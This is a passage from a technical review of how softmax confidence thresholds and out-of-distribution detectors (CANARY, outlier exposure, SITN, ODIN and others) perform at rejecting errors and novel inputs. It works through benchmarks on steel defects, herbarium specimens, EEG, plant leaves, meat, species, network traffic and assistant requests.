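Energy and the maximum logit are clearly worse than softmax confidence at this task. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than guessing.

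CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 settings, as measured by the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates, minus the rate that a perfect ranking would give. By AUROC, it did so in 379 settings, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. This is good evidence that CANARY rarely does harm, but the count doesn't measure the size of the gains, which are 0.1 to 0.9 points of AUROC in the table. Averaged over all acceptance rates, accepted errors per 1,000 inputs fell from 98.2 to 98.0 on ViT-B/16 and from 155.3 to 153.3 on EfficientNet-B4. The 385 settings also overlap heavily, since most are the same corruptions at different strengths.

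CANARY's gains are larger where softmax confidence is weaker. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training. CANARY added 0.08 points for the version with the better softmax ranking and 0.42 for the other. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects in unusual settings, the gains were about zero for the first version and 1.04 points for the second. Developers can thus estimate from clean data whether the method is worth adding. It needs only about 0.6 gigabytes of stored features and 50 microseconds per image.

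CANARY cannot catch a shifted image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim tested only whether it detects errors on known classes, so their results don't show whether it would reject a photograph from a new class.

### Training on outliers

All the scores above leave the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure changes its training. Developers collect images from outside the known classes and train the network to give them equal probabilities for every class. The loss is

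loss = cross-entropy on familiar images + α · cross-entropy between the outputs for outliers and equal probabilities

where α sets how much the outliers count. ACET applied a similar idea to altered noise images, while outlier exposure normally uses real pictures.

It produced by far the largest improvement in Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, lowering the average FPR95 of softmax confidence from 37.2% to 14.9% and raising the AUROC from 89.8% to 95.9%. The individual datasets differ widely:

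| Novel data | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Other objects and animals (Tiny ImageNet) | 43.3% | 2.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 42.3% | 13.5% |
| Textures | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.8% | 1.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 23.6% | 25.9% |

The result on Tiny ImageNet was probably near-perfect because the outliers came from a similar source. MNIST images, which look nothing like ordinary photographs, became slightly harder to detect. How developers use the outliers also matters. A variant that blends them with familiar images had an average FPR95 of 39.5%, which is worse than ordinary training.

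Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, where detection improved on most new-class datasets but not on MNIST. They also tested a related approach, where the network learns an extra class for everything unknown. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Both approaches depend on choosing outliers that resemble the novel inputs the system will receive.

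In the same experiment, Li and colleagues tested the classifier on shifted images of the known classes, namely photographs from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure cut its accuracy on these images by over 10% and also reduced its accuracy on familiar images. They attribute this to the training objective, which pushes the network towards uncertainty on a broad range of pictures. A blurred photograph of a cat may share features with the outliers, and the network has learned to ignore those features or treat them as evidence for no particular class.

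Li and colleagues measured the classifier's loss of accuracy, but not how well softmax confidence detected the additional errors. If confidence also falls on the images that are newly misclassified, the filter may reject most of them. But it would have to improve considerably just to offset the additional errors. In the invented example of degraded data, 2,500 of 10,000 predictions were wrong, and the filter accepted 65% of those errors. If outlier exposure lowered the accuracy from 75% to 65%, there would be 3,500 errors, and the FAR would have to drop to 46% to keep the number of accepted errors the same. The filter would also have fewer correct predictions to accept.

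Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether a system should cope with shifted inputs or flag them, since training for one can undermine the other. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner would usually want its classifier to keep working on the new images. Outlier exposure could make that harder, even while it helped the classifier reject images of something else entirely.

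## Evidence from applied and deployed systems

The best evidence about a deployed filter would come from an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of the decisions the system has accepted in service. A field trial, in which researchers run the filter on data they want to label but outside normal operation, is weaker evidence. In a benchmark, researchers use images or signals from the application but choose the test inputs themselves, often damaging some artificially or adding novel ones from unrelated collections. Of the eight studies discussed here, none is an audit. One, on pressed plants, includes a field trial, and the other seven are benchmarks.

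### The same threshold on steel and on pressed plants

*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) presents a prototype phone app for inspecting steel surfaces. A network classifies each photograph as one of six types of defect. The app proposes what to do with the piece only if the softmax confidence is at least 0.90 and exceeds the second-highest probability by at least 0.10. Otherwise a person decides. The second condition is redundant, because a confidence of at least 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 for any other class.

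The images come from a public benchmark, and the task is error detection. The network classified 268 of the 270 test images correctly.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 12 | a person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 223 | a person |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 33 | the app |

The filter caught both errors, so its false acceptance rate (FAR) was zero. But it sent 237 images, or 87.8%, to a person, and its true acceptance rate (TAR) was only 12%. In hindsight, a threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors and accepted 256 images, but two errors are too few to set a threshold by. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose their threshold before the test, without a systematic search, and advise factories to choose their own. The filter sent so many images to a person because the network was underconfident, with a mean confidence of about 80% and an accuracy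 of 99%.

The perfect record on accepted images is also weak evidence, because 33 correct decisions in a row are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 89%. To show that the error rate on accepted images is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 accepted decisions without an error, which at this acceptance rate means photographing almost 2,500 pieces of steel.

Blur, noise and changes in brightness lowered the network's accuracy to 87.8% at the mildest setting, 38.5% at the middle setting and 33.7% at the strongest. These accuracies were measured without the filter, so they don't show how many errors it would have accepted. At the middle setting, 166 of the 270 predictions were wrong. If the filter had accepted 10% of those and still only 12% of the correct ones, more than half of the app's automatic decisions would have been wrong.

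The benchmark also has no images of undamaged steel, so a flawless surface is a new-class input for this classifier. A working mill presumably produces many such surfaces.

Bateux, Koss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets*, trained four networks on images of pressed plants (herbarium sheets), each to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the plant is in flower. A threshold of 0.90 had a very different effect here, rejecting between 21% and 52% of the validation images. The table shows results for the flowering network. The last two columns, again for error detection, can be calculated from the first three.

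| Threshold | Rejected | Accuracy of accepted labels | TAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 91.8% | 86% | 48% |
| 0.90 | 37% | 95.1% | 69% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 98.6% | 34% | 3% |

A confidence threshold of 0.90 rejected 58% of the images given to a ready-made classifier for 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. Of the accepted labels, 80% were right, compared with 44% without a filter. The same threshold gave an accuracy of 95% on flowering and 100% on a few dozen pieces of steel, so engineers can learn very little about how a threshold will perform on their own system from its results on another.

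Bateux and colleagues tested their fruiting network by repeating a study in which botanists had labelled about 15,000 specimens by hand. The botanists had found that invasive plants in New England fruit 26 days later than native ones on average. Bateux and colleagues used the network to label roughly 16,000 specimens of the same species from the same herbaria. When they accepted every label, the difference was 9 days. With a confidence threshold of about 0.99, it was 25 days, and the average error in a species' mean fruiting date fell from 31 days to 14. However, the threshold rejected about 72% of the specimens, which left three species with too few to estimate a date.

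The match with the botanists' result is good evidence for the filter, since the researchers chose the threshold for its accuracy on validation data, not for how well it reproduced that result. But averages can hide wrong labels when errors early and late in the year cancel out. The specimens also came from the same region as most of the training sheets, so the trial provides little evidence about how the filter handles novel inputs.

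The researchers turned the filter off for their largest application, which used more than 600,000 specimens to estimate how flowering dates had shifted over many decades. On 15,000 specimens labelled by hand, the choice of threshold made no noticeable difference to the estimated trends, whereas having fewer specimens made them much worse. A trend estimated from many specimens can stay accurate despite a fair number of wrong labels, but an inspector who scraps or ships a piece of steel based on one label needs that label to be right.

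### EEG recordings with altered signals

A benchmark of hospital recordings provides the clearest case of a threshold accepting a steady share of inputs while the network makes more errors. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to tell normal from abnormal brain activity in two-second pieces of electroencephalography (EEG) from more than 2,300 people. They then altered the test recordings in 15 ways that imitate equipment or processing mistakes, such as a wrong sampling rate or electrodes connected in the wrong order.

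Softmax confidence was close to useless for novelty detection. Its AUROC ranged from 38% to 75% and was near 50% for most of the alterations. The best alternative overall, SITN, reached 60% to 99.8%. SITN uses a generative model, trained on unlabelled recordings, that should turn familiar recordings into random noise. It then tests whether the output looks random. Bomatter and Gouk had helped develop SITN.

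They also measured error detection by using familiar validation data to convert softmax confidence into an estimated probability of being right, then rejecting predictions below 60%. They applied this filter to the original recordings, then to a mixture in which each recording also appeared at twice the sampling rate the network expected.

| Filter | Originals accepted | Accuracy of accepted | Mixture accepted | Accuracy of accepted |
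|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Adding the altered recordings reduced the accuracy of the softmax filter's accepted predictions by 14.5 points. The acceptance rate rose slightly, so an operator watching for a sudden drop in that rate would not have noticed the problem. The originals make up half of the mixture, so the results for the altered half can be calculated by subtraction. The filter accepted about 90% of the altered recordings, and only 55% of those predictions were right, little better than a coin toss. The true acceptance rate (TAR) was 92% on the originals and 91% on the altered recordings, but the false acceptance rate (FAR) rose from 73% to 89%.

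This example is harsher than most because, of the 15 alterations, Bomatter and Gouk used the one on which softmax confidence had its lowest AUROC. SITN reached 98.9% on the same alteration. With a mild filter that removes slow waves, neither score did well (51% and 60%).

Softmax confidence was still the better of the two at finding errors in unaltered recordings, which is why the combination had the highest accuracy. However, accuracy dropped again among the most confident predictions, so a much stricter threshold might not have helped.

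SITN rejected more than 99% of the altered recordings in this test, which was sensible because the network could barely classify them. But in a second set of recordings, used for diagnosing dementia, removing fast waves reduced the network's accuracy less, so a filter that rejected every altered recording would also discard many correct predictions.

### Leaves, meat and unknown species

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested novelty detection with a network that recognises healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases. The leaf photographs come from real orchards, and the novel images come from three standard collections (cars, textures and flowers). The table gives the AUROC for softmax confidence and six alternatives.

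| Method | Trained on non-leaf images | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | no | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | no | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy with further training | yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | yes, unlabelled and mixed with leaves | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
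| Extra class for non-leaves | yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Shah reports an error rate for softmax confidence of 100% on cars and flowers and 94.2% on textures at the usual 95% setting, but does not state which class counts as positive. The 100% figure means either that a filter set to accept 95% of leaves also accepts every car, or that a filter set to reject 95% of cars also rejects every leaf, and the filter would be useless in an orchard in both cases.

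Shah's text gives the softmax AUROC on flowers as 58%, not 41.5%. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if one calculation reversed the sign of the score. Even the higher figure is poor. Using the same network's features, the distance from an image to the five most similar training leaves separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%. The table shows almost no gain from using energy instead of softmax confidence, although Shah writes that energy is an improvement that requires no retraining.

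The easiest effective change was to replace the softmax with five separate outputs, each trained to indicate whether an image belongs to one class. Unlike softmax probabilities, which must sum to 1, these outputs can all be low at once. The change requires no novel images, and it raised the AUROC on cars by 27 points.

Shah leaves the extra class out of the ranking because it assumes labelled examples of novel images. But outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning used the same 1,600 non-leaf images, so the exclusion is hard to justify. The similarity of the leaf photographs probably contributed to the near-perfect result. Li and colleagues' network for classifying keyboards and porcupines also had an extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice.

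Softmax confidence can do well on a specialised task. In *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification*, Bramantyo, Faridi and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to classify meat as fresh or spoiled and as packaged or unpackaged. Their benchmark combines public images with their own indoor photographs of packaged meat from shops in Alabama. The novel inputs were 800 pictures without meat, such as empty trays and cutting boards. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 93% to 99% across the networks, and an error rate at the 95% setting of 1.7% to 24.2%. The energy score lowered that error rate on four of the five networks.

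The result may be good partly because the program blacks out everything it doesn't identify as meat before it classifies a picture. If it did this to the empty trays, the classifier may have received mostly black images. Bramantyo and colleagues didn't test the classifier without this step. They also varied the threshold only on pictures of meat, so the FAR at their reference threshold of 0.50 is unknown.

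Detecting undiscovered species is harder than rejecting empty trays. In *DeepTaxon*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 10,000 known species from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife photographs. They set softmax thresholds by two rules. The strict rule allowed no loss of correct identifications, so the threshold had to lie below the least confident of them. The looser rule allowed a loss of up to 5%. The table gives the FAR for novelty detection with their strongest image network and with their own retrieval model.

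| Novel images | Softmax, strict rule | Softmax, looser rule | Retrieval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 99.6% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Flowers | 98.3% | 73.8% | 50.6% |
| Dogs | 98.3% | 66.9% | 57.1% |
| Food | 76.8% | 25.5% | 4.3% |
| Cars | 53.6% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Aircraft | 40.7% | 7.1% | 0.1% |

Under the looser rule, the filter kept about 97% of the correct identifications and rejected most of the food, cars and aircraft. But it accepted nine in ten of the unknown butterflies, which a biologist would be looking for. ViM, a score that uses final-layer features, was no better under the strict rule, where it accepted at least 90% of each kind of novel image.

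The retrieval model looks up the 16 most similar species, with four photographs of each. A vision-language model then compares these photographs with the new picture and either names one of the species or declares the picture novel, without using a threshold. This method identified 60% of the familiar pictures correctly, against 38% for the network with the looser threshold. Wang and colleagues count a familiar picture declared novel as a wrong identification, so the two methods may have different TARs and the comparison isn't quite even. The retrieval method still accepted 84% of the unknown butterflies, despite using much more computation.

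### Network traffic and requests to assistants

Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), argue that testers should report how much a filter rejects. Their benchmark, built from public recordings of internet traffic, uses a network that labels connections as harmless or malicious from the sizes and directions of the first 100 packets. The novel inputs come from a separate set of malware recordings. Their score is ODIN, the variant of softmax confidence with a high temperature and a slightly changed input. For novelty detection, they found:

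| Traffic rejected | TAR | FAR | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 69% | 79% |
| 30% | 82% | 34% | 87% |
| 50% | 59% | 25% | 87% |

Raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% halved the false acceptance rate (FAR) and improved accuracy on the inputs that remained. Raising it further to 50% lowered the true acceptance rate (TAR) by another 23 points without improving accuracy. Most of the novel connections that still passed were dangerous to miss. At the best threshold, the network accepted 661 novel connections and labelled 659 of them harmless.

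These rejection rates apply only to this mix of traffic, in which about a quarter of the connections were novel. If 2% were novel and the threshold stayed at the 30% setting, the filter would reject about 19% of the traffic, and 93% of the rejected connections would be familiar. Rejecting 30% of that traffic would require a stricter threshold.

Which score worked best also depended on the task. GradBP, which measures how strongly a training step on the input would change the network, had a FAR of 18% at 30% rejection on the malware task, about half that of ODIN. When Meiri and colleagues switched to sorting eight kinds of harmless traffic, ODIN had the lower FAR, at 30% against 41% for GradBP.

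An older text benchmark shows that the performance of softmax confidence depends heavily on who writes the novel inputs. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) studied assistants that handle a fixed list of requests, for example about alarms and the weather. They asked people to write requests that the assistant could not handle, such as asking it to make coffee, and other people checked the resulting 4,590 requests. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 70.8% on these requests, and a threshold that caught 95% of them also rejected every request the assistant could handle.

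A generative classifier did far better, at 98.2%. It learns to predict the words in each kind of request, so it can estimate how likely a sentence is. To cancel out the effect of common phrasing, Gangal and colleagues divided this estimate by one from a second model trained on sentences with randomly replaced words.

They also got 95.8% from ordinary softmax probabilities with a different formula:

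Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of training requests that belong to class i. The sum is zero when the network's probabilities equal these shares, and the filter rejects inputs with a low sum. Suppose 60% of the training requests were about the weather. If a sentence gives the network no information about its class, the network's probabilities should equal the training shares, including 0.60 for "weather". A softmax confidence of 0.60 suggests moderate certainty, but the sum would be zero, so the filter would reject the sentence. With equal shares instead of the real ones, the AUROC was only 76.9%.

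On a second dataset, where the novel requests came from classes left out of training, softmax confidence reached 93.5% and the best method 95.8%. A developer who ran only this test would have had little reason to look for a better method. The classes in this dataset were almost equally common, which removes the problem with unequal shares. Gangal and colleagues also consider left-out classes an artificial substitute for real out-of-scope requests.

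Softmax confidence did badly with small recurrent networks in Gangal and colleagues' tests, and also with the larger BERT and GPT-2 models in Yang and colleagues' tests, which used 132 subject categories.

### Auditing a system in service

Auditing a filter requires true labels for the inputs it accepts, but operators usually install one to avoid having to label those inputs. If a steel mill used the inspection app for a year, its staff would look at every rejected picture and none of the accepted ones.

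Some errors are discovered later, but these are not a random sample of all errors. A customer may return a sheet with a serious defect that the app had classified as minor, but nobody complains about good steel that the app sent to be scrapped. Malware that a filter accepts as harmless may never be noticed. For medical recordings, the correct answer may become known only after months of further examinations, if at all.

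Benchmarks avoid the problem because the tester already has the labels, or at least knows where each input came from. But the tester also chooses how many inputs are novel and what they look like, and the results for butterflies and aircraft differ too much to predict what a deployed system would encounter.

The herbarium project would be an easy place to start checking confidence thresholds, because Bateux and colleagues published the labels for all 600,000 specimens together with the network's confidence in each. If the threshold rejects images at the same rate as it did in validation, about 180,000 of the flowering labels have a confidence of 0.99 or more. A botanist could draw 500 of these at random and check them against the specimen sheets. At the validation error rate, about seven labels would be wrong. Thirty wrong labels would be a clear sign that the threshold is less reliable on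 the full collection.
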